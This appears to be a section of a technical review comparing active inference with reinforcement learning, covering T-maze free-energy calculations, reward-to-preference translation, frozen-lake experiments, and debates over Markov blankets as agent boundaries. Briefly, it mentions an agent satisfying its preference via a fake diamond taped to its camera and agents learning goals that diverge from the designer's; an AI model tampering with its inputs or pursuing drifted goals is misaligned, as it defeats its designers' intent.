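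Let $\alpha$ be 0.9. The preferences come from a different maze in *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019), where a rewarding outcome has a log preference of +4 and an unrewarding one −4. Pointers get 0. Scaled to add up to 1, these preferences give food a probability of 96.4%, each pointer 1.8% and no food 0.03%. The values of $G$ for a single move are as follows, in natural units (nats; one bit is 0.693 nats).

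| Move | Cost from preferences | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start | 4.036 | 0 | 3.343 | 0.693 | 4.036 |
| Guess an arm | 4.036 | 0.368 | 3.343 | 0.325 | 3.668 |
| Read the cue | 4.036 | 0.693 | 3.343 | 0 | 3.343 |

The three moves score equally on preferences, because a guess is as likely to bring the worst outcome as the best. The agent chooses the cue because it is more informative. If the cue points left, the left arm then has a $G$ of 0.84, staying 4.04 and the right arm 7.24, so the agent goes left.

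The cue's advantage depends on the arms being unreliable. *Active Inference* (2026) describes a maze with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other, and attributes the agent's choice of the cue to the one bit of information the cue yields. But a guess in that maze yields the same bit, because finding the shock on the left shows that the cheese is on the right. With $\alpha = 1$, both moves in the table would score 3.343. The agent then prefers the cue only if it dislikes the shock more than it likes the cheese.

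The agent's choice also depends on the strength of its preferences. If the outcome "no food" has a log preference of 0 instead of −4, a guess gains 2 nats from the preferences, far more than the cue's information is worth, so the one-step agent guesses. Over three moves, guessing is a mistake if an arm traps the agent and can feed it on every move. It is then worth 6 nats on average, while reading the cue first is worth 7.2.

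An agent also needs to know that the cue is more informative than other places. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) examines models in which states and noise follow bell curves and states affect observations linearly. An observation's information gain is then $\frac12 \ln(1 + v/r)$, where $v$ is the variance of the agent's belief and $r$ is the variance of the noise. If $r$ is the same everywhere, the information term gives the agent no reason to go to the cue, and the paper's fixed-noise agent goes to the arm it already thought more likely and stays there. An agent whose model has less noise near the cue reads the cue and crosses to the other arm.

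### Curiosity or better planning

*Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) contrasts this behaviour with that of a purely goal-directed agent, which would go straight to an arm, but this is true only if the agent can't plan to respond to the cue. An agent following the fixed plan "cue, then left" reaches the good arm half the time, so without the information term the plan is no better than guessing. In *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), an agent that uses fixed plans and ignores information finds the start and the cue equally attractive.

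A planner that can choose its second move after seeing the first observation avoids this problem. With the original log preferences as rewards, guessing and staying is worth 0 over two moves, while reading the cue and then going where it points is worth $0.9 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 4 = 3.2$. The planner therefore reads the cue without a term for curiosity, just as Kaelbling and colleagues' agent listens for the tiger. In this maze, the information term makes up for a limitation of planning with fixed sequences.

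In *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments* (2023), the active inference agent always checked the cue and always reached the goal, in 5 steps on average. A greedy planner averaged 4.5 steps but succeeded only 56.75% of the time. The result shows that checking the cue beats guessing, but a planner that anticipates the cue would have been a stronger baseline.

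### Turning reward into preference

It is easy to translate a reward function into a preference prior. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define preferences over states by

$$C_\beta(s) \propto \exp(\beta R(s)),$$

so the log preference is the reward times $\beta$, plus a constant. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the preferences on the most rewarding states. Sajid and colleagues accept that the contrast between reward and preference is "in one sense" a false distinction, since either can be read as the other. They add that matching a distribution is still different from maximizing a reward.

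Suppose an agent prefers the kitchen with probability 0.8 and the garden with probability 0.2, and can see where it is. One door always leads to the kitchen. A second leads to the kitchen 80% of the time and otherwise to the garden. An agent that maximizes the expected log preference takes the first door. An active inference agent takes the second, because its risk is 0, compared with 0.22 for the first. It prefers this mixture to being certain of either room, which violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Doubling $\beta$ raises the preference for the kitchen to 0.94. The first door's risk is then 0.06 and the second's is 0.11, so both agents take the first door.

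Da Costa and colleagues prove that this agreement holds generally in the limit of very large $\beta$, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and known transition probabilities and rewards. In that limit, differences in reward are so large that the other terms in $G$ can only break ties, so any plan that minimizes expected free energy also has the highest expected reward of all fixed plans. If several plans tie, the agent picks the one that leaves its future state most uncertain, which they describe as keeping options open.

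The best fixed plan isn't always the best policy, though. Da Costa and colleagues show that the standard method chooses optimal actions when planning one step ahead, but isn't guaranteed to over longer horizons. Suppose one door leads at random to a red or a blue room. In the red room, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0, and in the blue room the rewards are reversed. A second door always earns 0.6. Any fixed plan through the first door earns 0.5 on average, so the standard method takes the second. An agent that can see the room's colour before choosing a direction should take the first door and earn 1.

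*Sophisticated Inference* introduced a method that fixes this by working backwards from the last step. The value of an action includes the expected free energy of the best action in each situation that might follow:

$$G(a \mid s) = D_{\text{KL}}[Q(s' \mid a, s) \,\|\, C_\beta(s')] + \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a'} G(a' \mid s')\big].$$

This has the same structure as the Bellman equation, and Da Costa and colleagues prove that it maximizes reward over any finite number of steps when $\beta$ is very large. Their results also apply to POMDPs.

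Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, translate in the other direction by treating expected free energy as a negative value function. The reward at each step is the log preference for the observation plus an information bonus. Ordinary reinforcement learning methods can then train the agent. The bonus depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on the world, so this reward is Markov only if the state includes those beliefs.

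The remaining difference is partly about where the reward belongs. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) describes a reinforcement learning environment as coming with its reward, and an active inference agent as pursuing its own preferences in any environment. Singh and colleagues had already allowed for this by placing the critic inside the animal. Moving the goal into the agent also doesn't prevent tampering, since a fake diamond taped to the camera can satisfy a preference for images of diamonds just as it can earn a reward.

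### A frozen lake with a moving goal

Sajid and colleagues compared the two approaches on a three-by-three grid representing a frozen lake. One of two squares holds a frisbee and the other is a hole. Reaching the frisbee scores 100, and an episode ends at either square or after 15 steps. The active inference agent's model has 18 hidden states, one for each combination of the agent's nine possible positions and the two possible arrangements of the frisbee and hole.

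Its competitors were two versions of Q-learning and a Bayesian reinforcement learner. The Bayesian agent keeps probability distributions over the transitions and rewards, samples 50 possible worlds from them, and acts on the average of their solutions. A fifth agent used active inference with no preferences. Each agent completed 200 runs of 500 episodes. In one condition the frisbee stayed in place, and in the other it swapped places with the hole five times.

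| Agent | Average score, goal fixed | Average score, goal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Q-learning, randomness fading to 0 | 80.44 | 65.13 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

With a fixed goal, the Bayesian and active inference agents performed almost equally well. When the goal moved, the active inference agent recovered after one failed episode. Its five failures in 500 episodes lowered its score by one percentage point, which accounts for nearly all of the drop. The reinforcement learners took about 40 episodes to recover from the first swap, and the Bayesian agent took longer to recover from each later swap.

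The difference comes from what each agent's model contained. The active inference agent's model included the two possible arrangements, so it could infer from one fall into the hole that the arrangement had changed. The Bayesian agent instead counted how often it had found a reward in each place, so it adapted more slowly the more experience it had, like the averaging agent whose machine stopped paying. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with explicit beliefs about the arrangement might do as well. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of including the right hidden variable in the model, and an agent can do that without using expected free energy.

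Sajid and colleagues also varied the rewards, keeping the goal fixed and converting each reward into a matching preference. Whenever the goal had a positive reward, the Bayesian and active inference agents scored between 99.4 and 99.9 and took about three moves. When the only reward was −100 for the hole, every agent avoided both the hole and the goal and scored 0. With no rewards, Q-learning circled for all 15 steps and scored 0, while active inference scored 44 and the Bayesian agent 40. Sajid and colleagues argue that a scheme based on reward can't produce meaningful behaviour without rewards. But the Bayesian agent kept exploring nearly as much as the active inference agent, because it was still uncertain about the rewards.

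A clearer difference appeared when the active inference agent had to learn how its surroundings produced observations. With no preferences, it covered the unexplored squares without revisiting old ones, and took new routes in later episodes. Sajid and colleagues then let it learn its preferences from whatever it experienced most often. Some agents came to seek the frisbee, while others fell into the hole repeatedly and came to prefer it. An agent that learned about both the lake and its own preferences went straight to the hole after five trials.

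These hole-seeking agents are successful by the standard of active inference because they settle into a consistent way of behaving. A designer who wanted them to reach the frisbee would consider them failures. When agents learn their own preferences, the designer doesn't have to specify a goal, but nothing ensures that the agent's goal matches the designer's.

### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

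Someone normally has to specify the preference prior, and its form matters as much as the form of a reward function. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) tests four kinds in a three-by-three grid, where agents start in the top left corner and the goal is the bottom right. A *hard* preference puts nearly all its probability on one square, and a *soft* one spreads it according to distance. A *shaped* preference sets a different target for each step, which defines a route.

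Ten agents of each kind trained for 200 episodes. They had to learn where their moves led. They compared all 256 plans of four moves, of which six reach the goal. Agents with hard, shaped preferences all succeeded from the eighth episode onwards. Those with soft, shaped preferences took longer and still failed occasionally. Without shaping, performance collapsed at around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of the agents succeeding in most episodes. Soft preferences did marginally better than hard ones in this case. The unshaped agents also learned more about the grid and found all six routes, which might help them if one were blocked.

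The failures show that the risk term can be lower for a plan whose outcome the agent can hardly predict than for one that works. Suppose a hard preference gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. The risk is then 4.61 if the agent is certain to be on a wrong square and 0.08 if it is certain to be at the goal. If the agent has no idea where it will be, it assigns each square a probability of 1/9, and the risk is 1.91. A familiar route that passes through three wrong squares before reaching the goal has a total risk of 13.90. An untried plan with four completely uncertain steps looks better because its total is only 7.62.

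Shaping solves this, because each square on the prescribed route is then the preferred one when the agent reaches it. It also helps that each plan's probability depends partly on its variational free energy, which counts against unfamiliar plans. The agent then compares possible next actions by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with each one, so a single badly scored plan seldom determines what it does. Torresan and colleagues point out that the effect even encourages exploration. They conclude that specifying preferences amounts to designing a reward function, with soft and hard preferences corresponding to dense and sparse rewards.

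Shin and colleagues learn preferences from expert demonstrations instead of writing them by hand, but the goal still comes from people, in this case the experts. Their results are comparable to those of established methods that infer a reward function from behaviour.

### Where the information term comes from

Supporters of active inference often present curiosity as a consequence of minimizing free energy, whereas reinforcement learning adds it as a bonus. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute this. They argue that the natural way to extend variational free energy to the future is to keep its form and average over the observations that might come:

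$$\text{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\ln Q(s \mid o, \pi) - \ln \tilde P(o, s)].$$

This quantity differs from $G$ only in its first term, which contains the belief after the observation instead of the one before. Variational free energy penalizes moving away from the prior belief, and this version keeps that penalty, so information gain counts against a plan. Subtracting the information gain from this quantity gives $G$ exactly. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is in $G$ "by construction".

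In the T-maze, their version gives 4.036 for all three moves, so the agent has no reason to read the cue. This supports their main point that curiosity doesn't follow automatically. Their stronger claim, that such an agent explores as little as possible, is less secure, because with the preference model used for the table, the rest of the formula contains a bonus for information that cancels the penalty and leaves the agent indifferent to exploring.

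Millidge and colleagues propose replacing $G$ with the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires, over both states and observations. They argue that this objective has a clearer justification and keeps the same information term. Sajid and colleagues reply that agents with this objective don't seek information, because the objective leaves out the penalty for ambiguity. The T-maze supports their reply, since with exact beliefs the new objective equals the risk alone, which is 3.343 for every move.

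Friston's original defence is that an agent that minimizes free energy must expect to keep doing so, and will therefore choose plans with low expected free energy. Sajid and colleagues admit that this doesn't determine which formula to use for the future, and that researchers choose one that gives both exploration and goal-seeking. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) instead justifies the formula as a combination of Bayesian decision theory and the theory of optimal experiments. That is a good reason to use the formula, but it doesn't show that free energy minimization requires it.

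More recent work does derive expected free energy from variational free energy, by changing the model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) adds two sets of factors to the generative model, the preference prior and a group of *epistemic priors*. It proves that the variational free energy of the enlarged model equals the average of $G$ over plans plus a complexity term. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) writes out the epistemic priors. The one for states is

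$$\tilde p(s) = \exp(-H[q(o \mid s)]),$$

which favours states with predictable observations. In the T-maze it gives the cue a weight of 1, an arm 0.72 and the start 0.5, before the preferences play any part.

The proof shows that a single quantity can govern both perception and planning, which Millidge and colleagues had found missing. It doesn't fully answer their objection, because the designer chooses the epistemic priors to produce the information term. These priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs the agent is still working out, whereas a prior normally describes what the agent believes before it starts reasoning.

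Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, rewrite the additions as corrections to the entropy terms. They prove that the epistemic corrections aren't enough for proper planning, which needs another correction to turn inference about likely actions into a search for the best policy. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the epistemic priors to the model's unknown parameters, so an agent can also seek observations that help it learn how its world works.

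### Small mazes and fair opponents

Most of these tests are tiny, partly because comparing every plan becomes impossible as plans get longer. With four actions, there are 256 plans of four moves and more than a billion of fifteen. Researchers therefore discard unpromising plans early, search selectively, or train neural networks to propose actions. Active inference agents have also played video games such as Doom. Sajid and colleagues report that they did better there than reward-maximizing agents, but the reward-maximizing agents were active inference agents without the information term.

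Recent tests of the new derivations use somewhat harder problems. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) starts with a T-maze, then uses a maze with chance events and DoorKey-8x8, a small grid world that the agent sees only in part. Nuijten and colleagues found that, in three grid worlds, their full method outperformed versions without the planning correction or without the epistemic corrections. Such comparisons show that parts of the method help, but not whether it beats a Bayesian reinforcement learner that has the same model and can plan its responses to what it will observe. Sajid and colleagues left open how active inference compares with more complex reinforcement learners in changing environments.

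## Markov blankets as a definition of where an agent ends

In reinforcement learning, the modeller decides where the agent stops and the environment starts. Some active inference researchers hope to find that boundary in the system itself, using a *Markov blanket*. This is a set of variables whose values, once known, make what lies inside the set statistically independent of what lies outside. Judea Pearl introduced the term for networks of variables, where a variable's blanket contains the other variables a program needs to infer it.

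### A blanket in a network of six variables

In such a network, an arrow means that one variable directly influences another, and the arrows never form a loop. Part of the can-collecting robot might look like this:

$$\text{cans} \to \text{camera} \to \text{plan} \to \text{wheels} \to \text{position}, \qquad \text{battery} \to \text{wheels}.$$

*Knowing one's place* defines a variable's blanket as its parents (which influence it), its children (which it influences) and the other parents of its children. The plan's blanket is therefore the camera, the wheels and the battery. Someone who knows these three learns nothing more about the plan from the cans or the position.

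The battery belongs in the blanket even though no arrow joins it to the plan. Suppose that, given the camera image, the robot plans to drive with probability 0.5, and that the battery is flat 20% of the time. The wheels turn only if the robot plans to drive and the battery is charged. If an observer sees that the wheels are still, the probability that the robot planned to drive is 0.1/0.6, or one in six. That probability rises to one half if the observer then learns that the battery is flat, and falls to zero if the observer learns that it is charged.

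### From networks to living things

Karl Friston applies the idea to systems that change over time, such as cells. He divides their variables into *internal states*, *external states* and a blanket between them, which consists of *sensory states* and *active states*. The outside affects the inside only through the sensory states, and the inside affects the outside only through the active states. *Answering Schrödinger's question* gives examples of blankets that include the surface of a cell and carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web around a particular province.

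Friston's *free energy principle* holds that any system with a Markov blanket can be described as inferring its surroundings. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* extends this to anything that physically exists. The argument starts from the most likely internal and external states for each state of the blanket. Suppose that when the blanket's value is $b$, the most likely internal value is $0.5b$ and the most likely external value is $2b$. The most likely external value is then always four times the most likely internal value, so the internal state can be read as an estimate of the external state. The principle also holds that, on average, the internal state changes in the direction that lowers variational free energy, as an active inference agent's beliefs do.

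The definition doesn't determine which Markov blanket encloses the agent. Every variable in the robot's network has a blanket, and the battery's consists of the wheels and the plan. *The Markov blankets of life* describes blankets nested inside other blankets, so a cell and the animal it belongs to can both have one. Even if the theory is correct, an investigator needs a further reason to call one of these boundaries the agent's. If the definition did single out one blanket, the investigator could measure a system and calculate where it ends, whereas Lewandowski and colleagues had to choose which cells of the Game of Life made up their automaton.

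### A boundary in a model or in the world

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that the literature confuses two kinds of blanket. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a model that helps with calculations, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary around a thing. Baltieri (2021), a co-author, calls the first use instrumental and the second seemingly realist in a summary of the paper. The usefulness of Pearl blankets doesn't show that Friston blankets exist. For example, leaving the battery out of the network changes the plan's blanket without changing the robot.

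Both uses appear in the literature. *Multiscale integration* calls the blanket an "existential boundary" and identifies a cell's blanket with its membrane. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* describes it as a set of states that researchers use to "stipulatively individuate" a system.

*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the two blankets are one mathematical construct, applied to fixed networks in one case and changing systems in the other, and that the principle can serve as a modelling tool. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, see a continuum between the instrumental and realist readings. The instrumental reading is defensible, but it gives up the main advantage over reinforcement learning, where modellers already choose the boundary to suit their purposes. *Redressing the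 Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", because an agent has to represent its own boundary to work out what its actions cause.

### Separate wiring and separate statistics

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found two definitions of a blanket in Friston's work and proved that neither implies the other. The first requires that the inside and outside never influence each other directly. The second requires that, in the long run, they are statistically independent given the blanket's current state.

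Two rooms on either side of a corridor show why the lack of a direct connection isn't enough to make two things independent. The corridor warms both rooms slowly, and no heat passes directly between them. If the corridor was hot an hour ago, both rooms may still be warm even if it has since cooled, so the rooms' temperatures aren't independent given the corridor's current temperature.

Biehl and colleagues' counterexample has one external variable $\psi$, one sensory variable $s$, one active variable $a$ and one internal variable $\lambda$. Apart from random noise, they change at the rates

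$$\dot\psi = -\psi - \tfrac{2}{3}(s+a), \qquad \dot s = -s - \tfrac{2}{3}(\psi+a),$$

$$\dot a = -a - \tfrac{2}{3}(s+\lambda), \qquad \dot\lambda = -\lambda - \tfrac{2}{3}(s+a).$$

Neither $\psi$ nor $\lambda$ appears in the other's equation, so the system has the required wiring. But with $s$ and $a$ held fixed, the inside and outside still have a correlation of 0.15. The size of this correlation depends on the strength of the influences, and it falls to 0.005 if each $\tfrac{2}{3}$ becomes 0.1. In a second counterexample, the inside and outside influence each other directly, but the other influences cancel the effect exactly, so the statistical definition holds without the required wiring.

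Even a system that meets both definitions needn't infer anything. Biehl and colleagues showed that the belief which Friston's original argument assigns to the internal state can differ from the correct one by any amount. Newer versions of the theory assign the belief to the *most likely* internal state given the blanket. That state depends only on the blanket, so it can't carry more information about the outside than the blanket does, and it is unclear why the inference should be attributed to the inside. These problems don't affect active inference agents like those in the T-maze, because their designers give them a boundary and a model from the start.

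*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), a reply by Friston and colleagues, states that the principle covers only blankets that arise from sparse wiring, and acknowledges that early versions didn't make this explicit. This restriction excludes the second counterexample. Excluding the first requires an extra condition on *solenoidal flow*, the part of a system's motion that circulates, like water going round a drain without getting closer to it. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) derives a blanket from the absence of such circulation between inside and outside.

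### How common blankets are

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested these conditions on linear systems whose parts influence each other weakly. Call the external variable $y$ and the internal one $x$, and let $C_{ys}$ be the influence of $s$ on $y$, and so on. With one variable of each kind and noise of equal strength $\varsigma^2$, the system has an exact blanket only if this quantity is zero, ignoring smaller terms:

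$$-\frac{1}{4\varsigma^2}\,(C_{ys}C_{xs} + C_{ya}C_{xa}).$$

Each product measures how strongly one blanket variable drives both sides, as the corridor does with the two rooms. The sum is zero if influence runs in a circle, from the outside to the sensor, the inside, the actuator and back to the outside. Otherwise, the sum is zero only if the two products cancel or are both zero.

The condition on circulation is stricter. When influences are weak, it requires every influence between two of the four groups to be equally strong in both directions. In the wiring, the outside already can't act directly on the active states, so the active states can't act directly on the outside either. By the same reasoning, the sensory states can't act directly on the inside. Biehl and colleagues had reached the same result and questioned whether "sensory" and "active" were still suitable names. An animal's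 eye responds to a lamp without affecting it, and Aguilera and colleagues argue that living things depend on such one-way influences.

They also found that the principle gives little information about what a system actually does, because it describes an average over many histories. In one of their examples, a system spirals in towards a resting point while its average motion, given the blanket, points away from that point. Their proofs cover only weakly coupled linear systems, though they expect the problems to be worse when the coupling is stronger. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) reports similar difficulties in two standard models.

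*Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replies that something doesn't strictly need to lack solenoidal coupling to count as a system. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) accepts that blankets are rare in small systems but maintains that nearly all large ones have them. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) supports this by citing work on "soft blankets", which let some influence through. In that work, an index measures how far a system is from having an exact blanket, and the chance of finding a blanket between subsets of variables approaches 1 as the number of variables grows.

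Approximate blankets may be good enough, given the correlation of 0.005, and accepting them makes the principle more general. But if they are so common, they are a poor way to find an agent. If almost any division of a large system comes with a near-blanket, then an arbitrary patch of the fluid around a cell has one too.

### Interpreting a machine as an agent

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, take the boundary as given and ask when one can treat the system inside it as an agent. Their system is a machine with inputs, an internal state and outputs that depend only on that state. To interpret it, one chooses a POMDP and assigns each internal state a belief about the POMDP's hidden state. For the interpretation to hold, the belief assigned to the machine's new state after each input must be the one Bayes' rule gives, and the machine's output must be the best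 action for that belief.

Their worked example uses a POMDP that Sondik published in 1978, with two hidden states. The machine's state is a number $m$, interpreted as the probability of hidden state 1. It outputs action 1 if $m$ is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose $m = 0.5$, so the output is action 2, and input 1 arrives. The machine's own rule gives

$$m' = \frac{9}{5} - \frac{72}{5m+60} = 0.648.$$

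In the POMDP, action 2 leads to hidden state 1 with probability 0.45. Input 1 has a probability of 0.9 in that state and 0.4 in the other. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hidden state 1 given input 1 is therefore $0.405/(0.405 + 0.22) = 0.648$, the same number.

The machine never receives a reward, and the hidden states needn't exist. Its beliefs have to be consistent, but they can be wrong about the world, so the test doesn't involve the machine's surroundings. Biehl and Virgo see this as an advantage over the free energy principle, which derives the system's model from its real environment, so that model can't be mistaken.

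The conditions are strict for any particular POMDP, but it is easy to choose a POMDP that meets them. Take a light switch that changes state whenever someone flicks it. Let the hidden state be a variable that also changes with every flick, and let the reward be 1 for lighting the lamp when the variable is "on" and for leaving it dark when it is "off". The switch then always has the right belief and takes the best action. The same construction works for any machine whose next state isn't random. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine *together with* a POMDP, so this result is compatible with their definition, but they then need a way to distinguish useful interpretations from empty ones. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) continues this work by interpreting only a system's observable behaviour, without reference to its internal state.

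### A boundary that chemistry maintains

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, want a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer. They agree with Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan that reinforcement learning has no theory of the agent, and try to develop one by tracing where goals come from. An engineer gives a robot its reward, while an animal's reward may come from bodily setpoints, and those setpoints from evolution. But evolution requires organisms that already maintain and copy themselves, so it can't explain how the first such organisms arose.

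Hamidi and Deacon propose starting from *autogenesis*, a theory about two chemical processes that would each stop without the other. In one, catalysts speed up each other's production. In the other, molecules assemble into a container. If the catalysts also produce the container's molecules, a container tends to form around them and hold them together. When it breaks, catalysis can rebuild it. Hamidi and Deacon argue that the catalysts and container form a unit with an unambiguous boundary between itself and everything else, and that this unit can succeed or fail at persisting. A candle flame doesn't qualify, because it uses up the conditions that keep it going.

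Hamidi and Deacon also apply evolution to the other two dogmas. Abel and colleagues proposed adaptation as an alternative to searching for a solution, but didn't define the term. Hamidi and Deacon define it as two processes working together, one that improves fitness and one that produces novelty without any objective. In the second process, organisms move into new niches and alter them, and they only have to survive rather than be the best.

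They argue against the reward hypothesis by claiming that evolution violates the completeness axiom, because no single scale ranks grass against grasshoppers. This is unconvincing because the axiom concerns one individual's preferences, and a grasshopper might still be able to compare any two outcomes. They also argue that bodily needs act as constraints, which violate the independence axiom. This follows from Bowling and colleagues' example if the constraint limits an average, such as the risk of death.

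By this standard the can-collecting robot isn't an agent, because its goals come from its designer. Hamidi and Deacon consider self-maintenance necessary for agency, but not sufficient to explain it in humans. They acknowledge that they haven't shown how an autogenic process could start evolution in a brain. They also give no method for calculating where a particular system ends.

### Finding a blanket that moves

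A flame burns new fuel as it travels, so the molecules inside it keep changing. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) allows for this by letting the same piece of matter be outside, then part of the blanket, then inside. It defines a type of object by how the object's blanket behaves over time. That behaviour depends on the surroundings, so the definition is specific to an environment.

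Conditioning on the blanket's whole history also solves the problem of the two rooms, because someone who knows every past temperature of the corridor learns nothing about one room from the other. Likewise, the inside and outside in Biehl and colleagues' first counterexample are independent given the complete histories of $s$ and $a$, as long as each variable's noise is independent of the others'.

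The paper's algorithm infers the changing labels from measurements of a system's small parts. It is the only proposal here that takes measurements and returns a boundary, whereas Biehl and Virgo's test needs someone to mark off the machine first. The algorithm's trials used simple systems, including Newton's cradle, a burning fuse and a simulated cell. A burning fuse has a boundary but isn't an agent in any ordinary sense, so an investigator still needs another test to decide which of the objects the algorithm finds are agents. One candidate is Kenton and colleagues' causal test, which checks whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects.
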